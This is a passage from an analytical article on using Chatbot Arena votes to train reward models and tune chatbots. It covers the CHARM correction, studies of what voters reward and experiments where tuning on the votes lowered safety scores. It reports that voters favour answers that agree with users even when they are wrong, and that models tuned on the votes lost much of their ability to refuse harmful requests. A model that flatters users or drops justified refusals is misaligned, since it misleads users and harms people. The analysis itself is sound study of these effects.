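Even if the pool included the votes, Liu and colleagues might have reversed or removed some of the visitors' choices. They sent all pairs with human labels to the first stage of their process, where a language model wrote a guideline for each pair describing what a good answer would need. Trained annotators used these guidelines to label some pairs, and a group of strong models labelled others, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This relabelling could reverse a visitor's choice. The team also removed pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in any of their test benchmarks.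 One of those benchmarks consists of about 16,000 arena votes, so this filter would have removed other votes on the same prompts.

Nexusflow does not appear to have published the training data for its 2024 Athene reward models, so it is unclear whether they were trained on arena votes.

### Scorers that used only the prompts

Zhu, Frick and colleagues (2023) trained the Starling reward models on GPT-4's rankings instead of arena votes. GPT-4 ranked several language models' answers to each of about 183,000 prompts, some of which came from conversations on the arena's website.

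Some developers use the prompts later, when they tune a policy. The tuning runs in *R-Align* (2026) used prompts from an arena release. Qwen3-8B wrote new answers to these prompts, and judges trained on other data compared the answers.

In a less clear-cut case, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the tuning data of Nemotron 3 Nano, which include HelpSteer3 and the commercially usable part of the 140,000 release. The policy writes new answers to the prompts in these data and a judge compares every pair of answers, so this step does not use the original votes. But the judge follows the same design as NVIDIA's vote-trained judges, so visitors may have contributed both prompts for the policy and votes that trained its judge.

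### CHARM: correcting a reward model with whole-model scores

Developers can also use the arena's ranking instead of individual votes. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) first had five public reward models score many language models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a set of test questions. Models with higher arena scores generally got higher rewards. But the reward models greatly overrated some small preference-tuned models, such as Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, a Google model that researchers tuned with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

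CHARM treats the arena ranking as correct and adjusts the reward model to match it:

1. The researchers pick an overrated model and a reference model, here Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini. Both answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. They convert the arena scores of the two models into an expected win rate: P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − O)/400)), where O is the overrated model's arena score and R is the reference model's. If O is 1,200 and R is 1,270, for example, the overrated model should win 40% of the time.
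3. They compute the win rate implied by the reward model, using the Bradley-Terry formula on each pair and averaging the results. Suppose the overrated model's answers always score 1.39 higher, which implies a win rate of 80%.
4. They search for a single number, the offset, which brings the implied rate to the expected one when added to all the overrated model's scores. Here it is about −1.79, since a gap of −0.40 corresponds to 40%. (With varying gaps, the search minimises the squared difference between the two rates.)
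5. They label the pairs again with the adjusted scores. With this offset, an answer that led by 2.5 still wins, but one that led by 1.0 now loses.
6. They train the reward model for one pass over the new pairs.

Ties need no separate treatment because the arena score counts a tie as half a win, and reward models almost never give two different answers the same score.

The researchers measured the initial disagreement by dividing the difference between the two win rates by the expected win rate of the model that should win more often. In the example, this "mismatch degree" is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs without the offset. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their style.

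| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Trained without offset | Trained with CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The average gain is 0.74 points over the original models and about 0.6 over the controls. The Skywork model gained the most, including 5.2 points on chat questions. RM-Mistral did no better with the offset than without it, and the model that disagreed least with the arena got slightly worse. The adjusted Skywork model also agreed more closely with the arena about two language models that were not used in the correction.

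Zhu and colleagues then tested the effect on a policy by tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, once on pairs labelled by the original Skywork model and once on pairs labelled by the corrected version. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions, the original labels barely changed the share of instructions followed (from 72.1% to 72.3%), while the corrected labels raised it to 74.5%. Under stricter scoring, the corrected labels had a smaller advantage, at 68.5% against 67.9%.

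In the labels from before the correction, emojis were 2.4 times as frequent in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. In the corrected labels, they were only 0.6 times as frequent. Bold text went from 1.25 times as frequent to 0.88 times, while the small preference for length hardly changed. In this case, arena data reduced a preference for decoration that a reward model had acquired from other sources. The correction is crude because it penalises every answer from Gemma-SimPO, including whatever that model does often, so the reversal does not show that arena voters dislike emojis.

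Zhu and colleagues conclude that CHARM makes reward models less sensitive to style, but their results support this only for the Skywork model. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more attractive style. CHARM beat the control on these comparisons for Skywork (49.3% against 47.6%) but scored lower than the control for the other four models, by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

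CHARM uses only one figure from the arena, an expected win rate, which can change the label of any of the 20,000 pairs. That rate still reflects voters' shared tastes. If a language model wins votes through formatting, its arena score is higher, and CHARM would leave its reward correspondingly high. CHARM also assumes that a win rate from arena visitors' prompts applies to the training prompts. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the training prompts into six categories, the mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate offset for each category raised the Skywork model's RM-Bench score by another 0.9 points.

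### What recent recipes train on

Most reward-model recipes published in 2026 rely on curated data. HelpSteer3 and the Skywork sets appear repeatedly, and none of these recipes lists arena votes as training data.

| Recipe | Date | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | January 2026 | 164,000 pairs, including HelpSteer3 |
| ReflectRM | April 2026 | HelpSteer3-Preference; a further test with Skywork-Reward-V2 data |
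| EnGRICH | October 2026 | 60,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, Skywork, HH-RLHF and four other sets |
| STEP-GRM and RIGHTDIFF | November 2026 | About 109,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, Skywork and two sets on mathematics and code |

HelpSteer3 includes annotators' written reasons as well as their verdicts, whereas an arena vote supplies only a verdict. Developers want the reasons because even strong judges often pick the right answer for a bad reason, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the paper behind RM-NLHF. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. RM-NLHF therefore gives a judge extra reward when its critique makes the same main points as the human one.

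The lack of written reasons cannot fully explain why the votes are absent, because most of the pairs in such mixtures have none either. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a winner, so arena votes could have been included among the 48,000. Some teams may reuse established mixtures, since *EnGRICH* follows the design of RM-NLHF. *ReflectRM* (2026) also builds on HelpSteer3, but it creates extra training examples from the model's own inconsistent verdicts.

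*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM. It has the same lead author and uses the same four data sources as *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so the two November recipes are not independent evidence of what the field does. Both teams had a large Qwen model judge every pair and kept only the pairs where it agreed with the existing label. If they had included arena votes, this filter would have removed many of the votes where visitors' preferences differed from the Qwen model's.

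RIGHTDIFF tells the model that writes its training examples to treat length and decorative formatting as irrelevant unless the prompt asks for them. This instruction supplies a standard for separating style from quality, which votes alone cannot provide.

Some researchers use no human preferences in training. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge for consistency in its own verdicts and critiques, and uses arena votes only to test the result. This evidence doesn't show what the largest laboratories do, since they rarely publish their training mixtures and may have private arena data. At least one large developer still uses the votes, since NVIDIA trained its 2026 judge on them.

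### Why a small share is hard to trace

Suppose arena voters prefer formatted answers 69% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the rest of the training data shows no preference. If votes make up 1.4% of the data, the upper limit for InternLM2-Reward, formatted answers win 50.3% of comparisons with unformatted ones. A reward model that fits this average would score formatted answers only 0.01 higher, compared with 0.8 if it were trained on votes alone. If votes make up 6%, roughly PairRM's limit, the difference is about 0.05.

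Tuning can enlarge even these gaps. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a policy that initially formatted half its answers would format 53% at the optimum in the first case and 61% in the second. The three-point increase would be hard to detect in a real policy. An observer would notice the 11-point increase but couldn't see its cause.

The other training data is seldom neutral either. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF may also have favoured longer or more elaborate answers. If PairRM prefers such answers, the votes are only one of several possible sources of that preference.

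A small share of arena votes in the training data can still matter more than its size suggests. Reward models take the prompt as input along with the answers, so they can learn different preferences for different kinds of prompt. If almost all the casual questions in the training data came from the arena, the votes would largely determine how the model scored answers to casual questions, even if they made up only 1% of the data.

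To isolate the votes' effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. PairRM's card, the InternLM reply and NVIDIA's cards include no such comparison. Later adjustments make the effect even harder to isolate. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, corrects its rewards for length and gives a bonus to concise, good-quality answers, so the length of the tuned model's answers depends on the developers' correction as well as on any preference its judge learned from voters.

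## What the released votes reward

Arena voters don't give reasons for their votes, so researchers have to infer what they like by comparing winning and losing answers. Two detailed analyses of the recent releases both found that voters favour structured formatting and strongly dislike refusals. There is weaker evidence that voters are unusually fond of long or flattering answers. In the datasets compared so far, paid annotators favoured longer answers even more than arena voters did.

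### A method for finding preferences

Most studies of preference data start from a list of suspects, such as length or politeness. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. (The first version of their paper dates from October 2025.) They combined the arena releases of 100,000 and 140,000 votes and treated them, and six other datasets, as follows:

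1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two answers.
2. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 "features", with only about four active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to capture one common way in which answers differ. A feature is positive if the first answer shows it more and negative if the second does.
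3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two sets of values clearly correlate. On the arena data, 22 of the 32 features passed.
4. A regression estimates how well each remaining feature predicts the vote.

The regression has nearly the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

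P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × z + c × l)))

Here P is the probability that the first answer wins, z is the value of the feature, and l is the difference in word count. The regression fits a, b and c to the votes. Because the formula includes l, b reflects what the feature adds for a given difference in length.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. This is the first answer's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature, minus its predicted win rate when the second answer has more. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and the other answer 65%.

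The analysis excluded conversations that were not in English. It also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore describe votes on open-ended questions in English and omit the questions on which voters have the best chance of rewarding accuracy.

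The results are also correlations, which can be misleading. In Community Alignment, one of the other datasets, annotators tended to vote against answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, with an effect of −34 points, although three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the remarks about sustainability were usually irrelevant. For instance, someone who asked for formal outfits received advice on thrift shopping. A reward model trained on such votes could still learn to penalise the topic itself.

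### Refusals, formatting and sexual content

Seven of the 22 arena features reliably predicted votes. Refusing the user's request was the strongest predictor, at −31 points. Answers lost 21 points for cautious, noncommittal framing and 14 for avoiding sexual content or intimate roleplay. They gained 19 points for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, which differed between the answers in 45% of pairs.

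The formatting effect gives the more formatted answer a win rate of about 60%, a score gap of 0.38. That is half the gap in the earlier theoretical example, but at a β of 0.1 the best policy would still format 98% of its answers, up from half. The gap against refusals is larger, at 0.64.

The evidence for a preference for sexual content is less clear. The 14-point effect remained after Movva and colleagues adjusted for refusals, and when they excluded every pair with an explicit refusal. However, another feature, which a language model described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only one point. The two features evidently apply to different conversations, although their descriptions are similar.

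A few broad traits, each of which can be described briefly, account for most of what a reward model can learn from these votes. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of a simple formula that used only the traits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the reward model scored 0.716 on the arena votes and the formula scored 0.700. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored 0.789 and the formula scored 0.587. The reward model's score of 0.716 also means that arena votes on open-ended questions are fairly hard to predict.

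### Is a dislike of refusals a bias?

Whether voters are right to penalize a refusal depends on what the model refused. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found mainly toxic requests that one model had rightly declined. Voters almost always chose the other answer. The published examples include requests for a story that hints at sex with an animal, a script that dwells on the bodily functions of a cartoon character who is a minor, and an interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten her fellow passengers. One model declined the interview because of the "implied harmful acts", but plenty of published fiction is darker, and a voter could reasonably call this refusal excessive.

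These are the extreme cases. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature must also capture milder differences, such as partial or grudging answers. Movva and colleagues did not separate justified refusals from excessive ones, so the 31 points combine a preference for harmful content with annoyance at unhelpful models.

Arena visitors have good reason to be annoyed by a refusal, since they ask their own questions and often want the answer. An annotator who judges someone else's prompt loses nothing when a model declines, but the annotators of HH-RLHF also disliked answers that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering directly (−14 points). Arena voters don't reward every answer that goes along with a request, either. When one model falsely claimed that it could produce images and the other admitted that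 it could not, the false claim did not help (−3 points).

Replacing the voters with an LLM judge might not change much. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared several LLM judges with people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured answers that fulfilled potentially sensitive requests about four points less than people did, and the other judges were closer to the human votes. A developer could instead correct only the worst votes. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by reversing up to 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest.

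### Where other annotators disagree

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Arena voters and Reddit users often had the opposite preferences to the annotators of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics, with answers from 21 language models. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that a single model had written to reflect different values.

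- **Refusals.** The strongest arena preference is against refusing. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing cost an answer 14 points.
- **Jokes.** A flippant joke in place of substantive advice raised the predicted win rate on Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF.
- **Informal tone.** Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone. In PRISM, a dislike of that tone was the largest effect of all.

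Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made a second comparison in *Feedback Forensics*, using a fixed list of 40 traits. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer in each pair showed a trait more, if either did, and then checked how often people had voted for that answer. Their arena sample is 10,000 English conversations from the 100,000-vote release, so it overlaps with the data that Movva and colleagues used. They also analysed two other datasets, PRISM and MultiPref. Ferrara and colleagues tuned a small model on MultiPref, which contains paid judgements.

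The table converts their agreement scores into win rates. Each cell shows the share of votes won by the answer with more of the trait and, in brackets, the share of pairs that Gemini rated as differing in that trait.

| The answer that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 58% (96%) | 68% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| has more structured formatting | 62% (71%) | 75% (47%) | 73% (20%) |
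| is more factually correct | 68% (30%) | 76% (14%) | 76% (26%) |
| makes more confident statements | 62% (43%) | 65% (22%) | 61% (44%) |
| is more polite | 51% (42%) | 71% (34%) | 63% (58%) |
| uses more casual language | 60% (12%) | 60% (7%) | 35% (17%) |
| refuses to answer | 13% (7%) | 59% (5%) | 34% (16%) |
| contains less harmful information | 34% (6%) | 67% (6%) | 69% (12%) |
| compliments the user's prompt | 57% (17%) | 74% (14%) | 58% (7%) |
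| agrees more with the user | 66% (11%) | 52% (4%) | 56% (11%) |
| agrees with the user even if wrong | 65% (5%) | 32% (2%) | 46% (5%) |

Refusals do even worse here than in the first analysis, winning only about one arena vote in eight, probably because Gemini marked only fairly clear refusals, in 7% of pairs. PRISM's annotators also preferred an answer to a refusal, though less strongly, so arena voters disagree about refusals mainly with HH-RLHF and MultiPref. The datasets differ more clearly on harmful content. Where the two answers differed in harmfulness, arena voters chose the less harmful one a third of the time, and the other two groups chose it two thirds of the time.

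Arena voters' preference for informality looks weaker in this analysis. Casual language won 60% of the time, but responses differed in casualness in only 12% of pairs, and more formal language also won 53% of the time. The two studies' results may differ because Movva and colleagues removed factual questions and Findeis and colleagues kept them. Politeness made almost no difference to arena voters, while both groups of paid annotators liked it.

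Some of these conflicts come more from the prompts and answers than from the annotators. PRISM's participants were told to discuss contested subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to seem out of place. The HH-RLHF workers spent part of their time identifying harm. The four answers in Community Alignment hardly differ in whether they refuse, so the votes reveal little about whether its annotators prefer refusals.

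If developers mix a dataset where jokes count in an answer's favour with one where they count against it, the reward model may learn to tell the contexts apart, or the two signals may cancel out.

### Length, formatting and facts

Arena votes favour length and formatting, as critics often point out. In the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, though, arena voters had a weaker preference for both than voters in MultiPref and PRISM. They chose the more verbose answer 58% of the time, compared with 68% in MultiPref and 64% in PRISM.

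Experts prefer verbose responses only slightly less than non-experts do. For each pair of responses, MultiPref has separate votes from experts and non-experts, and a verdict from GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues measured each group's preference for verbosity on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Experts scored 0.30 to 0.32, non-experts 0.37 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. Hiring experts would therefore leave most of this preference, and labelling with a language model might increase it.

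These win rates depend on which answers people saw, so they do not show that arena voters are more discerning than paid annotators. If the longer answers in MultiPref were more often the better ones, its annotators had more reason to choose them. Neither comparison can separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content in longer answers. Arena's style control has the same weakness.

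It is even harder to tell how sensitive voters are to factual errors. Arena voters chose the answer that Gemini judged more factually correct 68% of the time, compared with 76% in the other two datasets. This gap may not mean that arena voters check facts less carefully, because Gemini judged correctness poorly. Two of the researchers labelled 101 arena pairs by hand. Where they and Gemini all saw a difference in correctness, Gemini picked the same answer as they did only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for verbosity and 89% for formatting.

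Gemini also tended to rate the same answers as more correct, better structured, longer and more confident. This overlap may be partly real, since good answers often have all of these qualities, but it may also reflect Gemini's biases. Voters who only liked long, tidy answers would then appear to reward accuracy.

Arena voters favor answers that sound certain. More confident answers won 62% of the time, while answers that acknowledged their limits or uncertainty more openly won only 41%. The preference for confidence is about as strong in MultiPref and PRISM, but the penalty for admitting uncertainty is specific to the arena. Answers that admitted it more openly won 53% of the votes in MultiPref and 48% in PRISM.

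At least one developer has entered a model with several of these traits. In spring 2025, Meta tested an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the arena that differed from the public release. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared the answers. In nearly every pair, the arena version's answer was more verbose, used more bold or italic text and sounded more enthusiastic. The comparison does not show why Meta made it that way or whether those traits won it any votes.

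### Do voters reward flattery?

Arena voters respond differently to compliments and to agreement. The answer that complimented the user's question more won 57% of arena votes, about the same as in PRISM and far below the 74% in MultiPref, so arena voters do not seem especially susceptible to praise.

Arena voters' preference for agreement is more worrying, because it held even when the user was wrong. Answers that agreed more with the user won 66% of arena votes, but only 52% in MultiPref and 56% in PRISM. Answers that agreed with a user's mistake still won 65% of arena votes, compared with 32% in MultiPref and 46% in PRISM.

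This is the most direct evidence of sycophancy in the votes, but it is thin. Gemini labelled a difference in false agreement in only 5% of the arena pairs, or about 500 conversations. The hand-labelled check covered ten traits, none of them about agreement, and deciding whether an answer endorses a factual error requires the kind of judgement Gemini did badly on. Findeis and colleagues also measured each trait separately. An answer that plays along with a strange premise or complies with a dubious request could count as agreeing with the user, in which case part of the effect is voters' dislike of refusals.

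The pattern only partly fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. MultiPref took its prompts from existing datasets, and its annotators penalized false agreement, as the conjecture predicts. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and showed no clear preference either way.

Movva and colleagues found no feature for compliments or agreement in the arena votes. This is weak evidence against a preference for either, because a method limited to 32 features can easily miss a trait that differs in one pair of responses out of 20. The analysis also excluded the factual questions, where agreeing with a mistaken user does the most damage.

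### Who votes, and how far they agree

Little is known about the voters. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that no study had examined the incentives or behaviour of the average arena user. The public vote log identifies people only by a scrambled code that Arena derives from their network address. People who share an office connection could therefore look like one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work could look like two. PRISM, by contrast, has detailed demographic information about its participants, so researchers can check whose tastes the data represent.

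Arena voters almost never judge the same pair of responses, so their agreement with one another is nearly impossible to measure, but their agreement with experts is easier to test. In an early check, Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of arena comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Voters agreed with an expert in roughly 73–83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79–90%. The voters came fairly close to expert level, but one model in each comparison was much stronger, and closely matched models probably produce more disagreement.

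Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

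The increase came partly from new, more demanding visitors, but voters who stayed for at least a month also became harsher. Those who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The rise persisted after adjustment for the difficulty, language and content of the prompts. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models and began to expect more.

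Votes that picked a winner were more stable, and the stronger model's share of them did not change in 2024. This is reassuring for developers who train only on such votes. It also suggests that voters were not becoming more careless, since more random choices would have pushed that share towards 50%. Tastes in style may still have changed, but the log can't show this because it has no text. Developers who use "both are bad" votes face a bigger problem, because that label did not mean quite the same thing in 2023 as in 2024.

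### Careless and manipulated votes

Nobody knows how many arena votes are careless. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* distinguishes between apathetic votes, cast by people with no reason to try, and arbitrary votes, cast when the answers are so close that a sensible person could choose either. The two look much the same in the data. The paper suggests looking for apathetic users rather than individual apathetic votes, by checking whether a user's overall ranking of models agrees with other people's.

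One estimate is that if 10% of votes were apathetic, two of the three models examined could move by five places in the ranking. Deliberate manipulation needs far fewer votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million were enough to change the top positions. An attacker can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer, and then vote for or against that model every time. The paper itself reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can also change the top of the ranking.

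Arena defends against manipulation with a test for bots, limits on the number of votes from each network address, and checks for malicious users, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The paper also warns that Arena tells companies when testing of their models begins and which aliases the models will have, which could make manipulation easier.

Rigged and apathetic votes are a less serious problem for training than for the ranking. A handful of votes may separate two models near the top, but a reward model learns from the whole set, and a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million are about 0.02% of it. Apathetic votes also do limited damage, because random errors weaken a shared preference without reversing it. If 10% of voters chose at random, the win rate for formatted answers would fall only from 60% to 59%. Filtering out bots and careless users would not remove the preference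 for formatting.

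## Training experiments: arena votes against curated preferences

Arena voters dislike refusals and favour formatted answers, but a model trained on their votes may not learn these preferences. To test this, researchers have to train the same model on different preference data, changing nothing else. Two published experiments do this with arena votes, and both found an effect on safety. In 2024, an open chat model became much less safe after preference tuning on the votes. In 2025, researchers traced a reward model's poor safety score to how arena voters had judged refusals. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on length, formatting or flattery.

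### One model, fourteen datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared preference datasets to find out which work best. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a chat model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had built on Meta's Llama 2. They used DPO to tune a separate copy on each of 14 datasets, then tested every copy on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

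Two of the datasets were arena releases, one of 33,000 votes from 2023 and one of 55,000 from 2024. Ivison and colleagues removed ties. They also removed conversations with more than one turn, because the two models' conversations diverge after the first turn but visitors vote on the whole conversation. This left 20,465 and 34,269 pairs. They describe no filter for toxic prompts.

The table shows the starting model, both arena sets and four of the other sets. HelpSteer is the 2023 predecessor of HelpSteer2, and Nectar is the set of GPT-4 rankings used to train the Starling reward models.

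| Preference data | Labellers | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Coding | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | Visitors | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| Arena votes, 2024 | Visitors | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 58.1 |
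| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 61.0 |

Training on the 2023 arena votes lowered the safety score by 24.5 points, and training on the 2024 votes lowered it by 33.7. None of the other 12 datasets changed it by more than 2.3 points. The two arena sets also had the lowest overall averages of the 14, entirely because of their safety scores. On the other five categories, the 2023 votes averaged 52.2, the fourth highest of the 14 and the highest of any human-labelled set. HelpSteer and HH-RLHF both averaged 51.1.

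The votes helped most with instruction following, where only UltraFeedback scored higher. The other human-labelled sets left that score between 43.4 and 45.4, close to where it started. Part of the gain may be due to style, however, because two of the three benchmarks in this category are versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the answers. Only IFEval checks instructions with a program. Ivison and colleagues do not report the three benchmarks separately for each dataset.

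The arena votes made little difference to truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The two arena sets raised the score by 1.9 and 0.1 points, while HH-RLHF raised it by 9 and UltraFeedback by nearly 13. The 2024 votes also lowered the coding score by 7.4 points, which Ivison and colleagues do not explain. Two sets drawn from web forums each lowered it by about 5 points.

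### What the fall in safety means

The safety score is the average of two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic replies. XSTest has 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. To do well on it, a model must refuse the unsafe requests and answer the harmless ones.

Ivison and colleagues published only the average of the XSTest and ToxiGen scores for each dataset, so it is unclear which test the arena-tuned models failed. The starting model scored 85.3 on XSTest, which implies about 98 on ToxiGen. If the model tuned on the 2024 votes still avoided hateful text as well as the starting model, its XSTest score must have fallen to about 18. A model gets that score if it refuses only one unsafe request in ten and answers all the harmless ones. If its ToxiGen score also fell, its XSTest score fell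 less, and it lost less of its ability to refuse.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that arena volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". The later analyses of the votes give more evidence that voters dislike refusals than that they like toxic content, but a model that learned either preference would score lower on safety.

### Other possible explanations

The 14 datasets differ in much more than who labelled them, but size does not explain the difference in safety. AlpacaFarm, a research project on preference tuning, has 19,465 pairs labelled by GPT-4, almost as many as the 2023 votes, and a model tuned on them still scored 89.5 on safety. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, including the 2024 arena votes, and also found that size matters less than content. SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about harm, gave the best safety results at every sample size, and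 10,000 of its pairs worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Human labelling is not the cause either. The model tuned on AlpacaFarm's human-labelled set scored 90.7 on safety, slightly higher than the one tuned on GPT-4's labels.

The arena answers came from older and often weaker models, which might have made them worse training examples. Ivison and colleagues tested this possibility with UltraFeedback by making three subsets of 10,000 pairs, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models. Training on these subsets gave safety scores of 90.1, 91.5 and 90.4, respectively, so weak answers did little harm when GPT-4 chose between them.

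An arena vote is also a single overall judgement, whereas UltraFeedback grades several qualities separately. But when Ivison and colleagues picked UltraFeedback's winners by its overall grade instead of the average of the separate grades, the safety score stayed at 92 and the average score across evaluations fell by only 0.7 points.

Prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, since the 2023 release includes some offensive conversations. A dataset with few unsafe requests also has few pairs in which an unsafe answer could beat a refusal. HelpSteer may therefore have preserved the model's safety simply because it contained few such requests.

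Three other results suggest that the prompts are only part of the explanation:

- HH-RLHF has many harmful requests, but its annotators preferred answers that did not go along with them. Safety rose slightly, to 93.1.
- Nectar includes prompts from the arena's own website, but with GPT-4's rankings safety again rose to 93.1.
- One subset of UltraFeedback uses prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. With GPT-4's labels, it produced the lowest safety score of any UltraFeedback subset (87.5) and the best instruction following (50.3).

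The ShareGPT result resembles the arena pattern on a smaller scale, so prompts from real users may account for a few points of the safety loss and much of the gain in instruction following. They are unlikely to account for the whole safety loss of 25 to 34 points, although none of these sets has exactly the arena's mix of prompts.

Ivison and colleagues chose the training settings in trial runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the settings may have favoured some of the curated sets. They also compared the 14 datasets on only one starting model and did not test other languages. Their results show that tuning on unfiltered arena votes made this model much less safe, and suggest that the visitors' choices were the main reason. Confirming that would require an experiment that keeps the prompts and answers the same and changes only the choices.

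### Tuning through a reward model

Ivison and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same 20,465 votes from 2023, then used it with PPO to tune TÜLU 2 on prompts from the conversations people had voted on.

| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
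| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

(For this comparison they cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, so some DPO scores differ slightly from those above.)

Training on the arena votes with PPO lowered the model's safety score by 12.4 points, about half as much as with DPO. Its instruction-following score still rose, to 49.7. Ivison and colleagues list safety among the categories in which PPO does better than DPO, by 2.3 points on average, but this advantage comes entirely from the arena votes. On the other four sets, PPO was 0.2 points worse.

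Two differences between PPO and DPO may explain the smaller loss, and the experiment does not separate them. First, Ivison and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model in PPO (β = 0.05) than in DPO (β = 0.01). Second, PPO trains the policy on its own answers. A model that refuses most harmful requests seldom writes an unsafe answer, so the reward model has few to reward. DPO instead raises the probability of unsafe answers that other models have already written.

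Neither method came close to the theoretical optimum, and the formula greatly overstates the change, as it did in the experiments with planted names. The 2024 and 2025 votes imply a score gap of about 0.64 against refusals. If the gap in the 2023 votes was similar, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would have cut the initial odds of refusing by a factor of about 360,000, and its safety score would have fallen much further than it did under either method.

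### Reversing 1,000 votes

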